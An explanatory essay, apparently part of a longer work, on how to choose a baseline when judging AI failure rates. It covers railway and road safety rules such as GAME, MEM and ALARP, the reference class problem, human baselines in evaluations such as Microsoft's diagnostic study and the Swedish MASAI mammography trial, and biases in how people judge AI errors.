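# Choosing a baseline for judging AI failures

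## What a baseline does in a safety argument

A baseline is what someone compares an AI system's failures with when judging whether they are acceptable. It may be people doing the same job, conventional software, a system already in use, or no system at all. Regulators need a baseline when licensing driverless cars, as do hospitals when buying diagnostic software. The idea is older than AI. Railway and nuclear engineers spent decades working out how much risk a new machine may add, and people who write safety arguments for AI have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

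The same failure rate can look good or bad depending on the baseline. Suppose a hospital tries an AI note-taker that listens to each consultation and writes the medical note. The hospital counts a serious error whenever the next clinician to see the patient lacks an important fact or has it wrong. The AI makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 notes (all figures in this example are invented).

Clinicians who write their own notes make 3 serious errors per 1,000 notes, so the AI is an improvement on them. The hospital also owns older template software, in which the clinician ticks boxes and the program prints fixed sentences. Its notes contain 0.5 serious errors per 1,000, and the AI makes errors at four times that rate. If nobody kept notes and clinicians relied on memory and on asking the patient again, the next clinician would go wrong after 12 consultations in 1,000, so the AI is excellent by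 that standard.

The comparison also depends on how the hospital defines a failure. If it had counted only false statements in the written record, keeping no notes would have produced zero failures. So the hospital has to decide what to count before it picks a baseline, and it has to count the same thing for the AI and the baseline.

### From a failure rate to a verdict

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which they were counted, such as notes written, miles driven or questions answered. The baseline's failure rate comes from a reference class, the group of cases that supplied the data. The clinicians' rate of 3 per 1,000 might come from every clinician in the hospital or only from those on the day shift. Risk combines how often a harm happens with how bad it is. In the note-taker example, all serious errors count equally,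 so the failure rate can stand in for the risk.

Developers of hazardous systems often set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Testing alone cannot finish that argument. It gives the hospital a number, 2 per 1,000, and the hospital still needs an acceptance criterion: a rule that turns a measured risk and a baseline into a yes or a no. Most such rules fit one general form:

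accept the system if R(system) ≤ k × R(baseline)

Here R is the risk per unit of exposure and k is a multiplier that somebody has to choose. For the invented note-taker, three values of k give these verdicts:

| Baseline | Serious errors per 1,000 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own notes | 3 | fail | pass | pass |
| Template software | 0.5 | fail | fail | fail |
| No notes | 12 | pass | pass | pass |

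Setting k at 1 requires the new system to be no worse than the old one. Setting it above 1 means accepting some extra risk, usually because the system has a benefit that the failure count leaves out. The hospital might tolerate a few more errors if the AI gave each clinician an extra hour a day with patients. Non-inferiority trials in medicine similarly test whether a new treatment is worse than the current one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

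Setting k below 1 requires the system to be safer than the baseline. One reason to require this is that the baseline may be getting safer every year, so a system that only matches it today will soon lag behind. Another is that the baseline may include people whose performance nobody would defend, such as drunk drivers. A lower k also leaves room for error if the measurements are unreliable.

The hospital needs a large enough sample to show that the AI makes fewer serious errors than its clinicians, who make 3 per 1,000 notes. If it has seen 2 serious errors in a single batch of 1,000 notes, the AI's true rate could plausibly be as high as 6 or 7 per 1,000. Forty errors in 20,000 notes give the same average, but the plausible range is then roughly 1.4 to 2.7 per 1,000, which is entirely below the clinicians' rate.

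### The older rules and their baselines

French railway engineers took the existing system as their baseline and in effect set k at 1. Their rule is called GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". *Different Types of Risk Analysis* (2018) explains this as being no more dangerous than what already exists for a similar function. French law now uses the near-identical *globalement au moins équivalent*, or GAME. A 2017 decree requires every new metro, tram or similar system to be at least as safe overall, for passengers, staff and third parties, as existing ones, taking account of how engineering practice has developed. That last condition means the baseline moves as practice develops, so a builder cannot comply just by matching the safety of a forty-year-old tram.

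STRMTG, the French state's technical service for such systems, limits what applicants can trade off under the word "overall" in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022). An applicant may not offset a weakness against collective accidents, such as derailments and fires, with gains on individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. An applicant who wants to argue from an existing system must also show that it has a good operating record, get the state's inspectors to accept it as the reference, and identify every difference between it and the new one.

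STRMTG applies the same principle to driverless road vehicles, and for these it publishes numbers. Its *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) starts from French crash data. On motorways, conventional vehicles have 1.89 fatal crashes and 38.9 non-fatal injury crashes per billion kilometres. The engineer multiplies the non-fatal figure by 2.9, because crash records miss many non-fatal crashes, and then multiplies both figures by 0.2, which is k. STRMTG justifies the 0.2 on the grounds that the standard should be a competent and careful driver and that the European Union has a target of cutting road casualties. The results are about 0.38 fatal and 22.6 non-fatal crashes per billion kilometres. A driverless service that matched the average motorist would have five times as many fatal crashes as the target allows.

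GAMAB doesn't cover systems that have no predecessor. Under French law, an applicant who establishes that no comparable system exists may rely on a dedicated safety study instead, according to STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025). Another weakness is that the existing system may be unsafe. In *Is it safe enough* (2017), van Veen describes the risk assessment that European law requires for changes to a railway. Comparison with similar systems is one of three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, along with following codes of practice and estimating the risk explicitly. Van Veen observes that this comparison assumes the current situation is safe. If it isn't, a new system can pass the comparison while being as dangerous as the old one.

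Minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, compares a new technical system with the ordinary risk of dying at the age when that risk is lowest, rather than with a predecessor. The 1999 edition of the European railway standard EN 50126 puts this risk at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, the figure for children between 5 and 15 in developed countries. A new system may add no more than a twentieth of that (k = 0.05 in the general formula), or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. The fraction is small because people live among many technical systems at once, so each can account for only a share of the added risk.

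MEM limits an individual's risk over a year, according to Global Railway Review, so whether a system passes depends on how much each person uses it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one serious note error in 1,000 kills the patient. Someone with five consultations a year then runs a yearly risk of 5 × 0.002 × 0.001, which is exactly the limit of 1 in 100,000, so the AI just passes. Someone with fifty consultations runs ten times the permitted risk. The clinicians' own notes, at 3 errors per 1,000, would fail for both patients, so a hospital that applied MEM strictly could have to reject both the AI's notes and the clinicians'.

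British regulators instead ask whether the operator could reasonably have done more. Risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal test dates from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which is quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The operator may refuse a precaution only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", so it may have to take a precaution even when the costs exceed the benefits.

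How far a safeguard's costs can exceed its benefits before an operator may decline it is a matter of judgment, and HSE says it has no algorithm for this. As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If a safeguard costs £2.5 million and should prevent one death, valued at HSE's 2001 benchmark of £1 million, its cost is 2.5 times its benefit. The operator would have to install it to protect workers or members of the public at high risk, but could decline it where the public risk was low.

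The baseline in an ALARP argument is the same system with one more precaution added. In most cases nobody does the arithmetic, because HSE expects the operator's precautions to at least match established good practice. For the note-taker, ALARP can give a very different verdict from GAMAB. If a cheap automatic check would remove half of the AI's errors, a hospital that doesn't use it fails the ALARP test, no matter how much more accurate the AI is than the clinicians.

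ALARP sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous activity could pass if every further precaution were extremely expensive. HSE therefore combines it with fixed limits, set out in 2001 in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for workers in all but exceptional groups. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below 1 in a million, HSE regards a risk as broadly acceptable and does not usually press for more precautions. Risks between those bounds are tolerable only if they are also ALARP. The note-taker's five-consultation patient, at 1 in 100,000, falls in that middle region. HSE has a separate limit for disasters. The risk of an accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

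Fixed limits also depend on a baseline, because HSE chose them by comparing risks. It justifies the 1-in-a-million figure by comparing it with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and with the risks people accept from gas, electricity and flying. The disaster limit is based on the risk from a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged to be just tolerable after improvements. HSE also compared nuclear risks with other risks in the first version of its tolerability document, in 1988. A fixed limit can become outdated because the comparison behind it was made only once, and HSE concedes that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death in construction, a dangerous trade by British standards, was 1 in 21,438, about a twentieth of the limit for workers.

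### The reference class problem

All of these rules need a baseline rate, and there is seldom only one candidate. Consider a note that a cardiologist wrote at three in the morning. Clinicians in general make 3 serious errors per 1,000 notes. Suppose that night-shift clinicians make 6 and cardiologists make 1.5. The note belongs to all three classes. An AI that makes 2 does better than clinicians in general and night-shift clinicians, but worse than cardiologists. The hospital cannot determine which rate the AI should have to beat from data on error rates alone, however much it collects.

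Narrowing the class until it fits the case exactly does not help much, because a closer match tends to leave less data. The hospital might hold only 40 notes by cardiologists on the night shift, none with a serious error. That record is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 70 per 1,000.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have usually treated it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as the frequency of an outcome within some class. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that it also affects versions of the rival accounts, including those that define a probability as a degree of belief or a physical tendency. His answer is that probability is fundamentally conditional. On this view, this note has a chance of containing an error only given some condition, such as that a clinician wrote it,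 or that a cardiologist wrote it at night. Each rate is true relative to its condition, so there is no single true rate to find. Hájek grants that this does not settle which rate a person should act on.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the failure rate that a safety argument permits. In the French crash figures, urban public transport has 28.4 fatal crashes per billion kilometres, against 6.31 for individual vehicles on roads that are neither motorways nor national roads. A driverless shuttle on a city street could plausibly belong to either class. If its operator compares it with buses and trams, the permitted rate of fatal crashes is about 4.5 times what it would be if the comparison were with cars. Part of that gap presumably arises because buses run among crowds of pedestrians. That is a decent argument for using the bus figure, but it is an argument about streets and traffic,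 and the operator has to make it openly. HSE similarly warns that too narrow a sample of accident records can mislead, while too wide a sample includes accidents that developed differently from the event in question.

The reference class problem is milder when judging a system over many uses than when judging one event. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when an analyst makes predictions about many individuals at once, though they cannot settle the individual case. A hospital deciding whether to buy the note-taker is much like that analyst. It can estimate how many of the notes the AI would replace come from day shifts, night shifts and cardiology, and weight the clinicians' rates to match. A court deciding whether one wrong note was excusable has no such mix to average over, so it must choose a single class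 and justify it.

### Two opposite mistakes

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized what he called the nirvana approach. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, his target was his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow. Demsetz complained that much writing on public policy presented a choice between "an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". An analyst who works that way finds a gap between the real and the ideal and concludes that the real arrangement has failed. Demsetz wanted analysts to compare real arrangements with each other, all of them flawed.

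The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) reprints the passage in which Demsetz listed three fallacies that the habit encourages, and each has a counterpart in the hospital. In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, a critic sees the AI's 2 errors and assumes that clinicians do better, without counting theirs. In the "free lunch" fallacy, a critic demands that a second clinician check every note and forgets the patients whom that clinician would otherwise have seen. The last is the "people could be different" fallacy, which the AI's supporters can commit as easily as its critics. A safety case that relies on tired staff to read every line of every note with full attention compares the AI with an unrealistic picture of hospital staff.

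Asking for something better than the present is compatible with Demsetz's criticism. Regulators do this under ALARP, but the better alternative has to be one that the operator could put in place, at a cost somebody has estimated. HSE reminds its inspectors that ALARP does not mean zero risk, which an operator can achieve only by stopping the activity.

The opposite mistake is to excuse a failure because something else fails too. "Humans also make errors" is true, but in a safety case it is at most a premise. It leaves open whether the human error rate is acceptable, whether the system would replace those humans, and whether an easy precaution would have prevented the failure.

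Nearly any system can look acceptable if the baseline is bad enough. STRMTG faced this problem with new tram lines, which draw some travellers out of their cars. If a tram builder could claim credit for the road deaths avoided, a poorly designed tram might still show a net saving of lives, because driving is so dangerous. STRMTG forbids this calculation because it says this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. The avoided deaths are real, and a city has good reason to count them when deciding whether to build a tram at all, but they are a poor guide to how well the builder should design the brakes.

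Averages can excuse failures in the same way. STRMTG's crash targets for driverless vehicles are averages, and it tells operators who meet them that they must still deal with any spot where their vehicle is unusually likely to crash. That might mean altering the junction or keeping the vehicle off the road in bad weather. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, a lower risk than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. But some of the danger fell on tenants, often young, whose landlords had skipped a simple safety check to save money, and HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

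## Which humans to compare with, and how to measure them

### Four human baselines

"Better than a human" can refer to any one of four kinds of people. One is the average person who does the job now, often tired and interrupted. Another is a qualified expert. Some safety arguments use an idealised person who is competent and always paying attention, such as the reference driver in some crash assessments. Others use a person working with tools, which may include the AI itself.

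The verdict on the hospital's note-taker depends on which of them the hospital chooses. The AI makes 2 serious errors per 1,000 notes, and the other figures are again invented:

| Human baseline | Serious errors per 1,000 notes | Is the AI at least as good? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians as they work now | 3 | yes |
| Cardiologists, as the experts | 1.5 | no |
| A clinician who is never tired or rushed | 1 | no |
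| A clinician who corrects the AI's drafts | 0.8 | no |

If the hospital wants to know whether switching to the AI would reduce errors, it should compare the AI with clinicians as they work now, because the AI's notes would replace theirs. In a cardiology clinic, that means cardiologists. The figure for clinicians who correct the AI's drafts supports buying the AI but having someone read its notes before they are filed.

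Nobody can observe a clinician who never tires, so the hospital would have to estimate that clinician's error rate. It might ask reviewers which of its clinicians' errors came from haste or fatigue and subtract those. Reviewers can easily excuse too many errors. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. An idealised person can still be a reasonable standard for what a hospital owes its patients, but it isn't evidence of how many errors people make.

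Doctors disagree about which doctors an AI should have to outperform. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, from 2021, covered eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and radiation oncologists. About 64% thought an AI that screens for disease would have to outperform the average specialist, and 80% thought so of an AI that helps with diagnosis. Among radiologists and radiation oncologists, 21.7% wanted a screening tool to outperform the best specialist, about twice the share among eye doctors.

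Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers too often compare AI alone with people alone, and should more often ask how much better people do with AI, though they accept that driverless cars need standalone tests. Researchers have to measure how well people do with AI directly, because the AI's own score is a poor guide to it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that bought the model because of its 92% score and gave it to its doctors might see almost no improvement.

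People's unassisted performance can also change after they start using AI. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI became routine, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study only compared results before and after, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, a hospital that measures its human baseline after adopting AI will get a lower baseline, which will make the AI look better.

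### What makes a human baseline sound

In 2025, Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the faults Wei's group documented, any of which can undermine a comparison: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

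The first step is to decide which people to sample. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) cite a claim that software had surpassed people at classifying images, which was based on a comparison with a single annotator. One person's score is weak evidence of how people in general perform. Cowley and colleagues recommend recruiting enough participants with the right level of expertise and excluding members of the research team. For the note-taker, that means sampling clinicians across shifts and departments, including those reluctant to take part.

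People and the AI should also face the same items, or at least items of matched difficulty, and the answer key has to be right. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked the keys of nine published tests of social and commonsense judgement. They gave 117 people a sample of 30 items from each test. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who trusted that key would conclude that people fail to recognise support more than half the time. A model could score higher than people just by sharing the opinions of whoever wrote the key.

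Time and tools matter because a test can impose handicaps that the job doesn't. Participants may have to hold instructions in memory, squint at small images on a laptop or work through hundreds of trials without a break. Cowley and colleagues recommend a small pilot study to catch such problems. They would keep fatigue in the test only when the researcher wants to know how people cope with tiring work, which is often the case in a safety argument. If clinicians write their notes at the end of a twelve-hour shift, a baseline from rested volunteers will understate their errors.

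Incentives are easy to overlook. A clinician writing a real note has a patient to care for, while an online participant may be trying to finish quickly. Cowley and colleagues suggest fair pay, attention checks and some easy items that anyone making an effort would get right. The economist Jason Collins (2024) describes a baseline with weak incentives in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*. Researchers took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers' questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the doctors' answers. The doctors were presumably writing in their spare time and might well write differently to their own patients.

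Finally, the baseline needs a confidence interval or a measure of how much participants differed, as Cowley and colleagues recommend. An average of 3 errors per 1,000 notes could come from a hospital where every clinician makes about 3, or from one where most make 1 and a few make 20. In the second hospital, retraining a few people might do more good than buying the AI.

Readers can check these things only if developers publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It criticises developers' reports that describe a model as above the human average without defining how expert those humans were. It asks developers to include the human baseline in their reports, even if the test's designers have already published one elsewhere.

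In these tests, a score below the human baseline is the reassuring result. In one of the standard's illustrative examples, science undergraduates score 60% on questions about laboratory problems, and a model that scores below 60% probably lacks the dangerous skill. If the undergraduates had been unusually good, or had used search engines, the threshold would be higher, and a capable model could score below it and wrongly appear safe. Under the standard, developers should also disclose whether they set such thresholds before or after they ran the test.

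Romero and colleagues want to replace these scattered human samples with a common scale. They place each test question at a level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. They estimate B separately for each ability, such as reasoning or knowledge, so that a given level means the same degree of rarity for each. On this scale, current AI models rank higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities.

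It is hard to estimate p because most of the world has never taken the tests. Romero and colleagues start from published results, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and use a language model to adjust each success rate for differences in age, schooling, language and health. To check the method, they had the model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and their best prompts gave low errors. This check covers only populations that took the tests, so the scale depends on the model's estimate for everyone else.

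A perfect scale of this kind could give "above human level" a definite meaning in a report on a model's abilities. But even a perfect scale would be a poor baseline for the note-taker, because most people in the world have no medical training and almost any system would write better medical notes than they would.

### What people can do and what they actually do

A person can know how to do something and still get it wrong. English speakers, for example, sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the correct form. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers should apply the same distinction when they compare people with machines, especially when interpreting machines' failures. A strange error may mean the machine lacks an ability,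 or it may come from a superficial constraint in the test.

One of Firestone's examples concerns images that look like meaningless patterns to people but that image-recognition software confidently labels as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The software has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "just a pattern". Firestone and a colleague gave people the same restriction by showing them the patterns with a short list of labels. People then tended to pick the software's label more often than chance, so the restriction accounted for some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision.

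Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons fair. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by passing images through a model of the human retina. They can give people the machine's limits, as in the crossword case. Or they can adapt the task to each side, as psychologists do when they reward rats with water and adults with money. A difference that persists under fair conditions is more likely to be deep. In Firestone's example, people easily judged whether two shapes were the same, while the image-recognition networks of the time did little better than chance, and none of the usual constraints explained the gap.

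These methods help scientists find out what a system is able to do. They can give the wrong answer for a safety case, because patients are affected by what a clinician or system actually does. A clinician who knows the right dose but writes the wrong one at three in the morning can still harm the patient, as can an AI that "knows" the dose but garbles it because of a formatting fault. A hospital should therefore test with the constraints that will exist on the ward and remove those that exist only in the test. The distinction between competence and performance is still useful for deciding what to do about a failure, since the hospital can often fix a formatting fault or a bad rota more cheaply than a lack of knowledge.

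### Microsoft's diagnostic system against unaided doctors

Microsoft's study of a diagnostic AI, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), shows how a carefully built test can still have a weak human baseline. The researchers converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The person or AI making the diagnosis starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file supplies findings only when asked. Another model marks the final diagnosis against the published one, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

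MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One role keeps a list of likely diseases, another argues against the leading theory, and a third watches costs. The researchers compared the system with 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, who had a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside resources.

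| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

According to the paper's summary, the system was four times as accurate as the doctors. Taken at face value, that result would pass almost any acceptance criterion, even one with k at 0.3, because the system misdiagnosed about a fifth of the cases and the doctors misdiagnosed four fifths.

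But few patients with such a disease rely on one generalist working from memory. A primary care doctor with a puzzling case would look things up, ask a colleague and probably refer the patient to a specialist. The comparison was also between individual doctors and a simulated panel, and the most accurate setting combined the work of several panels. Some of the gap therefore comes from working conditions that no hospital would impose on its doctors.

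Nori and colleagues anticipated much of this. They banned search engines because participants could have found the answers to the published cases online, because some search engines now display AI-written summaries, and because they wanted to measure the doctors' own ability. These are good reasons if the aim is to compare competence, and the AI also had to work from the case alone. But they don't justify using the result as a baseline for care. The researchers could have kept participants from finding the published cases without banning textbooks or conversations with colleagues.

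Nori and colleagues defend their choice of generalists by saying that no single doctor could master such a range of cases. They ask whether it is fairer to compare such an AI with an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. They call their measurement of doctors a first-order approximation, and suggest that the gains may matter most in remote places with few resources. The unaided doctor is a much more realistic baseline in a clinic with one generalist and no specialist within reach, though even that doctor could consult a book.

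The doctors also attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI's main scores cover all 304. This probably did not favour the AI, which tended to do better on the 56. A bigger problem is that the journal picks cases because they are hard and instructive, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy. The study therefore cannot show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. That could be its most common failure in ordinary practice, where most headaches have no serious cause.

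The doctors' accuracy also varied widely around the average. The 764 diagnoses came from only 21 doctors, and the best of them was right 41% of the time, twice the average. That doctor still did worse than GPT-4o, an older model that scored 49.3%. So the study is decent evidence that AI models beat generalists working alone at this exercise, but weak evidence about whether a hospital would make fewer diagnostic errors by using them.

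### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, measured people doing their real job. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by standard double reading. They later excluded 19 women, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

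In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard practice. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* explains that one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it.

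The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The detection rate alone can mislead, because a new method might raise it by finding more small, slow-growing tumours while missing more of the dangerous ones. The dangerous ones would later appear as interval cancers.

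Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority. An ordinary trial tests for a difference between two methods. If it finds none, the methods may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell. In a non-inferiority trial, the new method passes only if the data rule out that it is worse by more than a preset margin. A small trial can seldom rule that out, so the new method will usually fail.

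MASAI used a margin of 20%, so k in the general acceptance rule was 1.2. The AI group's rate had to satisfy the rule even at the unfavorable end of its plausible range. Accepting a k above 1 made sense because the AI was expected to save radiologists a lot of work.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval's upper end is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

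These rates amount to roughly 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, which is why the trial had to be so large. With a tenth of the participants and the same ratio, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.35 to 2.2, and researchers could not have ruled out a doubling of missed cancers.

The other results favoured the AI more clearly. Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Gommers and colleagues found that screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

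Current practice was the right baseline because it was what the women would otherwise have received. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Comparison with a single radiologist would have set a lower standard than the care Swedish women already received, and comparison with a flawless one would not have helped the health service decide whether to switch. Random assignment also avoided much of the reference class problem, since both rates came from the same population over the same months, and the median age in the two groups differed by about a month. The radiologists in the current-practice group used their normal tools and read real patients' mammograms.

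The result may not apply in other countries. The same *Viewpoint* notes that several countries struggle to sustain double reading because they have too few breast radiologists. Where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, the Swedish baseline is stricter than current care. The software also changes. *Performance across different versions* compared version 1.7, which was used in the trial, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but it was no better at flagging those that later appeared as interval cancers.

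### How comparisons change people's judgement

Even with good measurements, people judge AI partly by what they have just been thinking about. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they would be to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters when applying for a public-sector job. The researchers randomised which question came first. People who had considered human recruiters first were less worried about AI, according to the university's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who had considered AI first were more worried about human recruiters.

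The university's summaries give the direction of these shifts but not their size, so the shifts may be small. They still complicate using public opinion to set an acceptance criterion, because people's expectations of AI bias changed with the order of two questions, which has no bearing on how biased any AI system is.

Other experiments have found that people judge machines more harshly than humans for the same mistake. The World Economic Forum (2021) described one about an attempt to evacuate a town before a tsunami. When the evacuation failed, people rated the decision as more harmful and less moral if a machine had made it. They also said they would hire the human but not the machine. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which an AI's error made people doubt other AI systems more than a person's error made them doubt other people. This seemed to be because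 they thought AI could not learn from its mistakes.

Medical staff also hold AI to a stricter standard. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, surveyed a radiology department in Copenhagen after its new AI misclassified a patient's knee arthritis for the first time. On average, the staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI, which in effect sets k at 0.6.

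These results may show that people hold an unfair double standard, which could do harm if a hospital rejects an AI that would have made fewer errors than its staff. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. They told 594 Americans about a college that wanted to predict which applicants would fail to graduate. In a test, either a human officer or an algorithm missed 16 of 30 such students. The researchers also varied whether the college normally used an officer or an algorithm.

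When human officers were the norm, 55% of participants who saw the human fail still recommended humans for the future, but only 11% of those who saw the algorithm fail still recommended algorithms. When the algorithm was the norm, the figures were 18% and 19%. In a second study, about checking loudspeakers for faults, participants were more forgiving of the algorithm than of the human when the algorithm was the norm. Participants in both studies still rated the algorithm's mistakes as somewhat more serious. But much of the penalty seems to be for being new, which is a poor reason to reject a safer system.

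These were invented scenarios, and the researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance. Participants also saw only one side's error rate and had to guess the other's. People may be more even-handed when they have both figures. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease …* (2026), patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. They cared most about the error rate and having a second check, and much less about whether a human or an AI made the decision.

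Some people are too lenient with AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), teachers reviewed student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, their corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labeled as AI-generated. The label made no detectable difference when the score was too generous. A double standard against AI is therefore common but not universal, and a hospital that relies on staff to catch an AI's errors should also worry that they will be too lenient.

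Stoeckel draws a different lesson from the Exeter results. He warns that people who want the public to accept AI may talk about the failings of human decision-makers instead of showing that a particular system is fair. On this reading, saying "humans are biased too" distracts from the system's own faults and can make an untested, biased hiring tool seem acceptable.

His warning is strongest where the AI's error rate is missing. The mammography trial reported 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under ordinary reading and 1.55 in the AI group, so citing the human failures does not distract from the AI's. A vendor who mentions only the human figure has given half of a comparison, as has a critic who publicises an AI's mistakes without counting anyone else's.

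There can also be good reasons to hold AI to a stricter standard. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. Most of them expected technology not to make mistakes, a standard no real system can meet. But two pointed out that an AI's errors could be systematic, whereas one radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage. A hospital could use this difference in risk to justify a k below 1. The justification would be more convincing if the hospital chose k before the first error, as the Swedish researchers did with their 20% margin. The Copenhagen department, by contrast, asked its staff only after a patient had been misclassified.

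## Conventional software as the standard

The Swedish women who expected technology not to make mistakes may have been thinking of pocket calculators and cash machines, which run on conventional software. A programmer writes the rules that such software follows, whereas a learned model gets its behaviour from training on examples. The hospital's note-taker is a learned model, but the hospital buys it as software and staff use it on the same screens as their other programs, so they might reasonably expect it to be just as reliable.

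### What engineers expect of critical software

Safety-critical software starts with a written specification. The specification for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, might require the program never to exceed the hourly limit the nurse has entered. Engineers write tests for every requirement and record which tests cover it, so an inspector can spot any untested requirement. If the pump gives an overdose, an engineer should be able to reproduce the fault by running the same version of the program on the same inputs. After fixing the fault, the engineer adds the case to the test suite, and every later version has to pass it.

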